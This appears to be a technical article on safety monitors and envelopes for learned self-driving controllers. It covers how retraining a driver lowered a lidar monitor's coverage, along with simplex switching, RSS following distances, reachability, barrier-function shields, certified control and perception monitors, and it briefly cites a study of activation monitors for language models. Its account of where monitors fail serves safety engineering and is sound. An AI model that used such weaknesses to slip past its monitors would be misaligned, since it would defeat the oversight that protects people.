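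| | Crashes per km, with safety layer | 0.256 | 0.154 | 0.217 | 0.206 | 0.174 |

C5 was the safest driver at every traffic level without the safety layer, but C2 was the safest at every level with it. The gap was widest when the researchers doubled the number of vehicles. In that traffic, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the safety layer and 18% more often with it.

Averaged over the four levels, replacing C2 with C5 raised the complete car's crash rate by 13%, from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. A developer who had measured coverage with C2 and assumed that it still held for C5 would have predicted a fall to 0.1066 crashes per km, 39% below the observed rate.

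Training still made the complete car safer overall. With the safety layer active, C5 crashed about a third less often than C1, although C1 had far better coverage. Between C4 and C5, coverage fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, but the complete car became safer at every traffic level because the driver had improved so much.

C2 and C5 were not consecutive stages of training, but comparing them is realistic. A developer who released a new version only if it drove better alone would have rejected C3 and C4 and gone from C1 to C2 to C5. The first update reduced the complete car's crash rate by 40% and left coverage almost unchanged, while the second increased the crash rate. The developer could not have predicted this difference from the results for the driver alone.

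### Where the extra crashes came from

Terrosi and colleagues think coverage fell because training mainly removed hazards that the safety layer could already resolve. That alone cannot explain an increase in crashes.

With vehicle traffic doubled, C2 created 69 hazards per 100 km, of which the safety layer resolved about 52 and failed on 17. C5 created 51, of which the layer resolved about 31 and failed on 20. If training had only removed hazards that the layer was already resolving, coverage would have fallen but there would still have been 17 crashes. Crashes rose to 20, so C5 must have got into situations that the layer could not resolve and that C2 had either avoided or entered with enough time to brake.

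The researchers did not sort the crashes by type or report how fast each version drove, so the cause is unknown. C5 may have driven faster, which would have made late braking less effective. It may also have met different situations. Every run ended at the first crash, and in normal traffic C1 drove about 1 km between crashes and C5 about 3.4 km, so C5 often reached parts of a trip that C1 never did.

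Doubling the number of pedestrians had little effect on how often C2 and C5 crashed when driving on their own, but doubling the number of vehicles raised C2's rate from 0.50 to 0.69 and C5's from 0.29 to 0.51. C5's coverage was slightly higher with more vehicles than in normal traffic. The reversal was therefore largest in heavy vehicle traffic mainly because C5 had a smaller advantage over C2 there, which a drop in coverage could more easily cancel.

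### An alarm every ten to twenty-five seconds

The monitor's false-alarm rate was between 0.004 and 0.010 per time step. The simulation ran at ten steps per second, so the monitor raised a false alarm in an average of 2.4 to 6 of the 600 steps in each minute of driving. If each of these had been a separate event, there would have been one every 10 to 25 seconds.

The number of separate alarms was probably lower, because an alarm that lasts half a second fills five steps. Some alarms may also have been justified, because the researchers counted every alarm more than two seconds before a crash as false, including any correct warning that came three seconds before. Even so, a car that braked hard at anything close to this rate would be unpleasant to ride in and hard for other drivers to follow safely.

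Between C1 and C5, the false-alarm rate hardly changed in normal traffic or with more pedestrians. But it doubled at both levels with more vehicles, where the later driver needed the safety layer less often.

None of this affected the crash rates, because the brake was disabled when these alarms occurred. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022) proposes measuring how much safety a monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much it reduces the system's normal performance. The safety layer prevented 0.45 crashes per km with C2 and left 0.15, while with C5 it prevented 0.24 and left 0.17. The replay method cannot measure the loss in normal performance, because a false alarm never slowed the car.

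### How much could be chance

Terrosi and colleagues do not report confidence intervals or the number of crashes behind each rate. But each version of the driver made 600 runs at each traffic level, with no more than one crash per run, so each coverage figure for a single traffic level is based on at most 600 crashes.

The 95% confidence intervals here assume that every run ended in a crash, which makes them as narrow as possible, and that the crashes were independent. The interval for the 18% increase with doubled vehicles is about −4% to +45%, so on its own that increase could be due to chance. The interval for the average increase of 13% is about 2% to 26%, but it would include zero if fewer than about two thirds of the runs ended in a crash. In normal traffic, C5 with the safety layer crashed 4% more often than C2, but rounding in the published figures could account for the whole difference.

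These intervals are rough. They could be too wide because C2 and C5 drove the same scenarios, or too narrow because repeats of one trip with different seeds may have ended in similar crashes.

The drop in coverage, which averaged 17 percentage points between C2 and C5, is much harder to attribute to chance. Even if only 100 of every 600 runs had ended in a crash, the interval would run from about 10 to 23 points. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that coverage differed between these two networks, but weaker evidence that the difference was enough to make the complete car less safe.

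Coverage also fell between C2 and C5 in an earlier version of the results, but by less. In slides for a workshop in February 2021, Terrosi and colleagues gave coverage of 82% for C2 and 74% for C5. The slides describe 150 scenarios at four difficulty levels, a quarter of the later number. Combined with the published crash rates for the driver alone, these coverage figures would make the complete car about equally safe with C2 and C5, whereas the larger drop in the later results made it less safe with C5, the safer driver.

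### One training run of a very unsafe driver

All five versions came from a single training run, so the intervals above show how precisely the simulation measured these networks, not what another run would produce. In tests by Li and colleagues, changing only the random seed changed which scenarios a planner failed. A second run of DDPG might have produced a C5 whose remaining hazards the safety layer handled well. Terrosi and colleagues recommend repeating the training to find out how likely each outcome is.

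The driver was also far worse than any that a company would put on the road. On average, C5 crashed about once every 2.4 km alone and about once every 6 km with the safety layer. The researchers chose an immature driver because it crashes often enough for them to count the crashes, and they do not offer their figures as estimates for real vehicles. It is hard to guess how the effect would change in a mature driver. Its common and simple hazards would mostly be gone already, so the safety layer could have low coverage from the start. But its developer would probably have improved the safety layer too, using the hazards that remained.

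The simulated safety layer could prevent crashes but could not cause them. This more or less ensured that it would reduce the crash rate, and it did so for all five drivers at all four traffic levels. On a real road, hard braking can lead to a collision from behind. The researchers point out that this gives a better driver another way to make a car less safe. The driver might learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely if left alone, but that cause the monitor to brake in the middle of traffic. The published figures include no such crashes, so they could understate the problem.

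The researchers did not measure severity either, so C5's crashes with the safety layer may have been milder or more severe than C2's.

### What one example can establish

A single counterexample is enough to refute a general rule. The experiment is convincing evidence against the rule that coverage measured with an old driver still holds for a new one. It also counts against the rule that a driver that is safer alone makes the complete car safer, but with the statistical doubt described above.

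Popov and Strigini had already shown mathematically that coverage can rise or fall depending on the component being checked. The simulation showed that ordinary training can cause a large drop, even though nobody designed C5 to fail where the lidar monitor was weak.

The experiment is a single example, and Terrosi and colleagues say it does not show whether such surprises will be common or rare in real cars, only that a safety argument cannot assume they will be rare or impossible. They conclude that the driver and safety layer need to be tested together after every change to the driver, which they acknowledge is much more work than testing each separately.

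They mostly did not achieve their second aim, which was to find out what contributes to the effect. Five networks from one training run, with one safety layer, are too few to separate the influence of the training method from that of the monitor's design. They suggest several experiments, including training the driver on the monitor's alerts to see whether coverage falls further.

### Related experiments since then

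As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the original experiment or of a similar one with a better driver. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, finds a similar lack of evidence in its own field. The survey finds that studies of updating such systems do not show that an updated component keeps every property of the old one, and that there is little direct evidence on automatically recertifying continuously updated systems.

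The closest experiment in driving, *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026), kept the driving system fixed and retrained the monitor instead. It ran Apollo, a modular driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in the CARLA simulator. The monitor is a neural network that reads the messages passing between Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules and uses them to estimate the risk of a collision within the next few seconds. Cheng, Briand and Xie searched for scenarios in which the monitor was wrong and added them to its training data.

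Without any such retraining, the monitor detected 30 to 38 percentage points more of the dangerous moments than the best existing monitor in the comparison, at a false-positive rate of 5% of frames. That rate is at least five times the lidar monitor's, although the two studies define false alarms somewhat differently. Cheng and colleagues measured warnings rather than prevented crashes, so their results cannot be compared directly with coverage. But they define the monitor's performance over the situations that one driving system produces, the same dependence that appeared between C2 and C5. If Baidu changed Apollo, those situations would change, and so might the messages the monitor reads.

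Outside driving, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines almost the same question for language models. It tests four monitors that read a model's internal activations, across two models and twelve kinds of update. Some monitors became less accurate after an update, and retraining them on the updated model typically recovered about 98% of the lost accuracy. An update directly changes the activations these monitors read, whereas the lidar monitor in the driving simulation read only the road and responded to any given situation exactly as before. Its coverage fell because C5 brought the car into different situations, and recalibrating the monitor would not help with a hazard that braking cannot resolve.

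*ShieldNN* (2020), which predates the experiment, reports the closest thing to a contrary result. It describes a safety filter for steering around a stationary obstacle, and proves that the filter works if the car moves as a simple model of a four-wheeled vehicle predicts. In CARLA tests that applied the filter both before and after the driver's training, it reduced collisions with obstacles by 99.4% to 100%. The filter had only one kind of hazard to handle, so retraining could not shift the mix towards hazards that it ignored. It also corrected the driver's commands throughout the approach to the obstacle, while the lidar monitor's brake could act only in the last two seconds.

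## How a safety envelope is computed and enforced

In the CARLA experiment, nothing guaranteed that the emergency brake would act in time, so coverage depended on the situations each driver got into. A safety envelope is meant to remove that dependence. The safety layer passes on the learned driver's commands only while the car still has a safe way out, and takes over before the car loses its last one.

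### Why an envelope can hold for any driver

A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything, but no brake can now prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to show that a safety envelope has to exclude such states as well as actual collisions. If the car is *d* metres from the wall, travels at speed *v* and can brake at *b*, it is inside the envelope when

*v*² / (2*b*) ≤ *d*,

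that is, when its braking distance is no longer than the space ahead.

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. Ten times a second, the safety layer calculates where the driver's proposed command would put the car a tenth of a second later. If the command is to hold speed, the car will be 28 metres from the wall, which leaves enough room to stop, so the layer accepts the command. It also accepts the next one, which takes the car to 26 metres. The one after that would take it to 24 metres, so the layer rejects it and brakes. The car stops 1 metre from the wall.

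The layer accepts a command only if the car will still be inside the envelope afterwards, and a car that brakes from inside the envelope stays inside it. A safe action is therefore available at every step, however the driver chooses its commands. After retraining, the driver might accelerate towards the wall or stop well short of it. This would change when the layer takes over, or whether it does at all, but the car would not hit the wall.

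An envelope lacks this property if engineers compute it from the driver's own behaviour. Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, trained a neural network to steer a simulated car along a path, then trained a second network to find a boundary that the car would not cross. They could certify 99% of the boundary in a simple simulation and 86% and 91% in two more realistic ones. The wall calculation depends only on the brakes, but theirs depends on how the car moves under that driver's commands, so new weights would require a new certificate.

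### Simulating the way out

The wall example has a one-line formula because two numbers describe the whole situation. A real car also steers, slides and meets many obstacles at once. Hobbs and colleagues warn that methods for computing an envelope in advance generally do not scale to complex systems, and that the resulting envelope may be much smaller than it needs to be.

The alternative is to simulate the fallback while driving. The layer predicts where the fallback would take the car over the next few seconds, starting from the state that the proposed command would produce. It accepts the command if the predicted path avoids every obstacle and ends in a state where the car can safely remain, such as standing still in a safe place. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it needs something like a circular holding pattern.

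F-16 fighter jets carry a layer of this type, called Auto GCAS. It predicts where the aircraft would go if it levelled its wings and pulled up, and carries out that manoeuvre when the predicted path comes too close to the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system did not need to detect that the pilot was unconscious, because its prediction uses no information about the pilot.

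The layer checks each escape path before relying on it, so it can store the last one that passed. If the fallback's planner later fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the stored one. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the planner can then be an unverified neural network, provided the check is sound. A developer could therefore retrain the fallback's planner too without losing the guarantee.

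Simulation errors grow with the length of the prediction, so a car that needs six seconds to reach a safe stop requires a much more accurate model of its own motion than one that needs two.

### Handing over control and taking it back

A simplex architecture is a safety layer that switches between two complete controllers. The Boeing 777 has one, as Jackson, Richmond and colleagues note in *Certified Control* (2021). A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of those laws.

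Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety in deep-learning-powered autonomous systems*, demonstrate the switching rule on a pendulum that a motor must balance upright. They built a conventional controller and estimated the region from which it can always bring the pendulum back upright. A number measures how far the pendulum has strayed, from 0 when it is upright and still to 1 at the edge of the region. A neural network normally runs the motor. If the number reaches 1, the conventional controller takes over, and the network gets control back only when the number has fallen below 0.1. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time, since a correct command that arrives late can be as harmful as a wrong one.

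The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching. Without it, a car could brake hard, return control as soon as it was back inside the envelope, and then brake hard again. Other designs return control only after a specific event. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground, and some systems keep it until a person resets them. A late return is particularly useful with a learned driver, because a network that has made an error at a junction will probably repeat it if it regains control there. In a variant called Neural Simplex, another component retrains the network while the fallback is in control.

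The guarantee requires predicting where the next command will take the pendulum, but Nesti and colleagues' monitor checks only where the pendulum is now. A single bad command could in principle move it from inside the region to a point beyond recovery. They omitted the prediction because computing time was short and the estimated region was much smaller than the true one. The problem never occurred in their extensive tests, but those tests covered only the commands that one network produced, and a retrained network could produce worse ones.

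Doer/checker is another name for much the same arrangement. The doer drives, and the checker confirms that each command is safe. In the simplest version, a checker that detects a fault shuts both of them down, which is little help to a car in the middle lane of a motorway. Koopman, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent held by Carnegie Mellon University, therefore add a second doer with its own checker:

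1. The main doer plans the normal drive, while the second doer continuously plans a way to bring the vehicle to safety.
2. The second channel also sets limits on acceleration, braking and changes in steering, and the main checker rejects any plan that exceeds them.
3. The second checker stores each valid safety plan. If the next one is invalid or late, it uses the stored plan, provided that the plan still fits the vehicle's current state.
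4. A selector carries out the main plan if it has passed its check, and otherwise the safety plan. If neither is valid, it issues a default command.

The arrangement works only if the learned driver cannot override the checker. A simple checker tends to be more cautious than necessary, so a developer may be tempted to let the learned driver mark a situation as safe to avoid needless stops. A mistake introduced by retraining could then disable the check meant to catch it.

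### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A wall stays where it is, but the car ahead may brake at any moment. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that researchers at the driving-systems supplier Mobileye published in 2017, includes a formula for how far behind it a car must stay. The formula assumes an unfavourable sequence of events. The car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The car behind keeps accelerating throughout its response time, ρ, and then brakes less hard than the car ahead. The minimum gap is

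*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v*<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*<sub>r</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>f</sub>),

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, *b*<sub>r</sub> is the braking it can be sure of achieving, and *b*<sub>f</sub> is the hardest braking expected of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

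Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, *a* is 2, *b*<sub>r</sub> is 6 and *b*<sub>f</sub> is 8 metres per second squared. During the response time, the rear car speeds up to 21 metres per second and covers 10.25 metres. It then needs 36.75 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres. If the gap shrinks to this value, the rear car has to respond by braking.

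If the road is wetter than assumed and the rear car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 40 metres. With a gap of 22 metres, it would hit the stationary car ahead at about 12 metres per second (27 mph). Even on a dry road, if the sensors measure a 20-metre gap as 22 metres, the cars could collide at up to about 5 metres per second (11 mph).

The learned driver affects the formula only through *a*. Engineers can set *a* to the strongest acceleration the motor can deliver, which makes the gap long enough for any driver, or to the strongest the present driver normally uses, which allows shorter gaps. But with the second choice, if a retrained driver accelerated at 4 metres per second squared instead of 2, the minimum gap would rise from 22 to almost 26 metres. A layer that still enforced 22 metres would no longer guarantee a safe stop unless it also capped the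 driver's acceleration commands at 2 metres per second squared.

As Jackson and colleagues describe it, RSS assigns responsibility for avoiding each danger, and no crash happens if everyone on the road meets their responsibilities. That guarantee does not hold when a driver ignores a red light. The following-distance formula also covers only the car ahead, so a child behind a parked SUV requires a separate assumption. To allow for a child stepping out 10 metres ahead, with the half-second delay and hard braking from the Santa Monica example, the layer would have to limit the car to about 21 mph, whatever speed the retrained driver chose. The car would also have to go this slowly past parked vehicles with nobody behind them.

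### Predicting every state the car could reach

A single predicted path can be wrong because the car's position, speed and response to the controls are never known exactly. Reachability analysis instead calculates a region that contains every path consistent with the stated uncertainty. If the region does not touch an obstacle, none of those paths do.

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues computed and enforced a safety envelope on a racing car one tenth of normal size. Twenty times a second, their program calculates a chain of boxes enclosing all the positions the car could reach from its current state if it followed the learned driver's current command for one second. The first boxes are larger than necessary, so if they touch an obstacle or the edge of the track, the program uses any remaining time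 to calculate smaller ones. If the boxes still touch something, a fallback controller steers the car towards a gap. The learned driver gets control back after its commands have passed the check for 25 control periods, or 1.25 seconds.

The researchers used the same safety layer with four learned drivers, two trained by imitating a conventional controller and two by reinforcement learning. In simulation at 1 metre per second, with traffic cones on the track, the learned drivers kept control for between 13% and 61% of the time. The driver at 13% had learned to complete laps as fast as possible and took corners aggressively.

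The simulated car crashed in 93 of 1,440 runs. Fifty-three of the crashes happened at the highest speed, 1.5 metres per second, with the two drivers trained by imitation. If the runs were evenly divided among drivers and speeds, the car crashed in 22% of those runs and 3% of the rest. The researchers eliminated the 53 crashes by predicting further ahead. They say this was necessary because the simulator modelled friction differently from their real car. When the method didn't predict far enough ahead, the crash rate depended on the driver, even though the method doesn't use any information about how the driver works.

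The check also differs from the wall example in that it tests whether the driver's current command would cause a collision within a second, not whether the fallback could still prevent one. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the car could therefore enter a state in which every possible action ends in a crash. They had not verified the fallback controller, and the program needed the positions of the obstacles in advance.

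The real model car completed 80 runs without a collision, on a track with no obstacles. But most of the track was less than a metre wide, so holding any command for a full second usually led to a predicted crash. On average, the learned drivers were in control for only 9% to 26% of the time, depending on the driver and settings, so these runs mainly tested the fallback.

Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine reachability with a condition that they proved in advance. If the condition holds, the car can still reach the next point on its planned route at a suitable speed. Small disturbances made the car break this condition often, and a fallback that reacted every time would have interrupted the drive constantly. Their layer therefore distinguishes three zones:

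- In the green zone the condition holds and reachability predicts no collision, so the learned driver keeps control.
- In the yellow zone the condition has failed but no collision is in prospect. The learned driver still keeps control, while the layer works out a state to which the car could return.
- In the red zone a collision is possible within the prediction, and the fallback steers the car towards the prepared state.

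This reduces unnecessary takeovers but weakens the guarantee. In the yellow zone, the car is guaranteed to be safe only for the period covered by the reachability calculation. Both checks also assume that the vehicle model is accurate to within a set tolerance.

### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

A switching layer does nothing until the car reaches the boundary, then applies the fallback in full. A shield based on a control barrier function starts earlier and changes the driver's command as little as possible. The barrier function, *h*, is positive inside the envelope and zero at its edge. For the car and the wall, it can be the distance left over after braking:

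*h* = *d* − *v*² / (2*b*).

The shield limits how fast this spare distance may shrink. The less of it is left, the more slowly it has to shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. At each step, the shield looks for the command closest to *u*<sub>des</sub>, the driver's own command, that satisfies this condition. If *u*<sub>des</sub> already satisfies it, the shield changes nothing.

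In the wall example, the condition limits acceleration to at most *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1). The table gives this limit for a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, with α set to 1 per second. A negative limit means the car must brake at least that hard.

| Distance to the wall | Spare distance, *h* | Limit on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 25 m | 2 m/s² |
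| 45 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 15 m | −2 m/s² |
| 30 m | 5 m | −6 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² |

The shield may never intervene if the driver brakes gently from 50 metres. If the driver tries to hold its speed, the shield restricts it slightly at 45 metres and heavily by 30. A larger α makes the correction later and more abrupt. With α at 4 per second, the car could hold its speed until it was 30 metres from the wall.

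The limits are the same for every driver, as long as the car can always obey them. Full braking always satisfies the condition here, so a permitted command exists everywhere in the envelope. With several obstacles, the shield must satisfy several conditions at once, which can conflict. If a car has to brake for an obstacle while a lorry follows close behind, there may be no command that keeps a safe distance from both. Engineers therefore have to show that some command satisfies every condition throughout the envelope, which Hobbs and colleagues identify as the main difficulty of the method.

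### Making the driver supply the evidence

All the calculations so far start from a distance or a position, which in a car usually comes from complex perception software. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is hard to build a monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when needed, and prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions. In falling snow, for example, lidar detects many nearby points that are only snowflakes. A simple monitor that filters out scattered points may also miss a thin obstacle, but without the filter it will brake for snow. Distinguishing snowflakes from obstacles takes complex software that engineers may be unable to verify.

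In a proposed design called certified control, the main driving system does the complex work and must send the monitor a certificate with every proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that support the action and any necessary interpretation of them, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The sensor signs its readings electronically, so the driving system can choose which ones to include but cannot make any up.

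For the action "continue ahead", the certificate consists of lidar points. Each one is evidence of a clear line from the sensor to the place where the laser pulse was reflected. The monitor makes three checks:

- Every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
- The points extend across the full width and height of the lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

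If all three hold, nothing wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. The driving system can leave out snowflakes because the remaining points are dense enough. If it leaves out a real obstacle, the missing points create a gap and the monitor rejects the certificate.

Jackson and colleagues tested this on another one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates in the confetti when the way ahead was clear. It rejected them when the researchers made the driving software wrongly filter out the cables. The researchers proved the monitor's 32 lines of code correct by hand. The software that produced the certificates had 2,162 lines, nearly all of them in two general-purpose libraries, but a conventional monitor that filtered out snow itself would have to rely on similar code.

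If a retrained driver produces poor certificates, the car will therefore stop unnecessarily, but the driver cannot make the monitor accept a blocked lane as clear. This protection is incomplete because the monitor can miss a tall, thin pole that fits between the points. It also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. The method requires a driving system that can justify its actions with specific sensor readings, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge does not suit an end-to-end network.

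### What the guarantees take for granted

The table lists what each design has to assume, in the versions described above.

| Design | Sensing | Brakes and road | Other road users | If an assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, car and wall | Distance and speed are correct | Full braking is always available | The obstacle does not move | The fallback takes over too late |
| RSS following distance | The gap and both speeds are correct | The car can brake at *b*<sub>r</sub> or harder | The car ahead brakes no harder than *b*<sub>f</sub> | The car hits the one ahead |
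| Reachability on the model car | The car's position is correct and the obstacles are known | The vehicle model is accurate and the prediction covers the time needed to stop | Nothing else moves | The car leaves the predicted region, or the warning comes too late |
| Barrier-function shield, car and wall | Distance and speed are correct | Braking is as strong as in the formula | The obstacle does not move | The correction is too small |
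| Certified control with lidar | The readings are genuine and obstacles are larger than the gaps | The stopping distance is correct | Nobody enters the checked space afterwards | The monitor approves a path that ends in a collision |

Engineers can protect against errors by assuming worse conditions, but this makes the car harder to use. In the RSS example, a car that allowed for weak brakes on a wet road would have to keep a gap of 40 metres at all times instead of 22. Other drivers would often move into a gap that long, and the safety layer would brake each time.

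Retraining can undermine the assumption about sensing. In many cars, the safety layer gets the positions of other road users from the learned driver's own perception networks. Retraining the driver then changes those position estimates as well as the proposed command, so the envelope is no longer guaranteed to hold for every driver. A safety layer with its own perception avoids this dependence.

### A changed vehicle and a changed driver

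An envelope can also become wrong even if the driver is not retrained. Tyres wear, brakes weaken, passengers add weight, and engineers may redesign a component. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens if the shield still uses the old figures for the vehicle.

They simulated a simple vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting any of ten circular obstacles. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning drove it, and a barrier-function shield corrected the commands. For each obstacle, the shield required the distance to its edge to be at least the braking distance,

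*m* *v*² / (2*F*<sub>b</sub>),

where *m* is the vehicle's mass, *v* its speed towards the obstacle and *F*<sub>b</sub> its maximum braking force. Halving the braking force doubles this distance, and so does doubling the mass.

The researchers trained five networks with the shield active, using a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2 in the simulation's units. They then varied the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5, the mass from 0.4 to 1.6, and the force available for acceleration, running 100 trials with each network at every setting. At the lowest braking force, the vehicle needed four times the braking distance that the outdated shield allowed for.

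With the old values in the shield, collisions occurred mainly when the braking force was low or the mass was high. After the researchers entered the correct values, no collisions occurred at any setting they tried. The shield now intervened more often when the brakes were weak. When the brakes were stronger than before, it restricted the network less and the vehicle reached its goal more often.

Stolz and colleagues then retrained the networks with the corrected shield, either briefly or from scratch. This helped the vehicle reach its goal when more acceleration was available, but made little difference in most other cases. They expect retraining to matter more in complex vehicles and for drivers that operate closer to their limits.

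The corrected shield had already eliminated the collisions, so retraining could only improve how well the vehicle did its task. The researchers did not retrain a network with the outdated shield still in place, so the result does not mean that retraining has little effect on safety in general. The simulation also gave the shield the exact positions of all the obstacles, none of which moved.

A change to the vehicle makes the envelope wrong until someone corrects its parameters. A correct envelope stays correct when the driver is retrained, as long as the safety layer does not depend on the driver's perception or on assumptions about its behaviour. Retraining can still expose an error that was already in the envelope.

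Suppose the layer in the wall example is still set for braking of 8 metres per second squared, but worn brakes can manage only 6. The old driver always brakes 40 metres from the wall. At 20 metres per second the car now needs about 33 metres to stop, so it never hits the wall and nobody discovers the outdated figure. A retrained driver holds its speed until the layer intervenes at 25 metres, and the car hits the wall at 10 metres per second (22 mph). Because the crash would first appear after the retraining, investigators could easily blame the new driver for a fault in the safety layer.

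## Monitors that watch the neural network itself

If the perception network fails to detect a child, a safety envelope that relies on that network cannot check the car's distance from the child. Another kind of monitor therefore looks for signs that the network's output is wrong. The correct output isn't available while the car is driving, so these monitors rely on indirect evidence.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts monitors by the source of their evidence, which may be the network's inputs, its internal activations, its outputs or other sensors. The source also affects how much of a monitor remains valid when the network's weights change.

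### Unfamiliar inputs

Networks tend to perform worse on data unlike their training data, so an input monitor looks for such data, known as out-of-distribution inputs. Fog or a faulty camera changes how a scene looks but not what is in it. An overturned lorry is a familiar object in an unfamiliar state. A dog is a new kind of object to a network whose training labels did not include animals.

Simple statistics can detect changes of the first kind. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes a monitor for a network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. A program computes four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. The researchers set limits that exclude the most extreme values, such as the outermost 1%. A new image raises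 an alarm if any of its four properties is outside the limits. In a car, this monitor would raise an alarm in thick fog but not for a dog on a sunny road, because all four properties of that image would be within the limits.

Some developers detect unfamiliar content with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. But Ferreira and colleagues warn that two networks can learn different features from the same data. The autoencoder may then generalise differently from the network it is supposed to protect.

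An unfamiliar input also does not always cause an error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* uses the term "model scope" for the set of inputs that a network handles correctly. This set includes some inputs unlike the training data and leaves out some that resemble it. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar data would therefore reject some correct outputs and accept some wrong ones.

### Putting a box around normal activations

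An activation monitor reads the network's own intermediate values, which reflect how that particular network has processed the input. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, describe a simple version for networks that sort images into classes, such as types of road sign. Developers build it after training the network:

1. They run the network on its training images and record the activations in a layer near the output. They keep only the recordings from images that the network classified correctly.
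2. They group the recordings by class, then divide each class into clusters of similar recordings.
3. For each cluster, they note the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form a box with one dimension per neuron.
4. They widen the boxes if the monitor raises too many false alarms.

When the network classifies a new image, the monitor raises an alarm if the activations fall outside every box for the predicted class.

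Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with two classes, here called A and B, and a layer of two neurons. The four training inputs of class A produce the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box for class A therefore runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The five inputs of class B give a box from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second.

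Suppose a new input produces (0.48, 0.35) and the network predicts class A. The second value is too low, so the monitor raises an alarm. It would also raise one for (0.45, 0.512), which is barely outside the box. Widening the box by 10% would raise the second neuron's upper limit to 0.513 and prevent that alarm.

Wider boxes cause fewer false alarms but miss more errors. In a test with a network that had learned only five of the ten handwritten digits, widening the boxes by about 9% eliminated the false alarms. For traffic signs, Henzinger and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to cover the normal variation, so they used larger clusters and widened the boxes by 10%.

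### Confidence and consistency

The easiest output to monitor is the network's own confidence score, but a network can be wrong with high confidence. If it misses an object completely, there may be no score to check. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested low confidence as a warning that a lidar object detector had missed something, and it performed worse than chance. They suggest that scenes with missed objects usually contain more objects, so the detector is likely to be confident about at least one of them.

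Other methods estimate uncertainty from how much several predictions for the same image disagree. The predictions can come from separately trained networks, or from one network run several times with random parts switched off. Both approaches need extra computation for every image, which a car may not have time for. According to the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow for real-time use, and the faster approximations may not be reliable enough.

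Consistency checks use the fact that objects do not normally vanish. If a pedestrian appears in one frame, is missing from the next and then reappears, the detector has probably made an error. This rule does not depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after retraining, but it cannot catch a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame. Other checks compare a camera network's output with lidar measurements or with a second camera.

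### Predicting failures

A monitor can also learn directly from the network's mistakes. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues trained one for a road-sign classifier in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024). They added haze and blur to ordinary images of signs, at many strengths and in many combinations, and measured the classifier's accuracy on each combination.

In one example, the car may drive normally if accuracy is above 70%. Between 40% and 70% it must limit its top speed, and below 40% it must stop or hand over to a person. A second network learns to assign these three labels from the image alone. It does not need to identify whether rain or grease on the lens blurred the image.

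*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a car with several learned drivers. The monitor chooses the best driver for the current context, such as the weather, time of day and type of road. If none can be trusted, it switches to a verified fallback.

The monitor assumes that the probability of driver *c* breaking a safety rule, such as leaving its lane, in context *ξ* is

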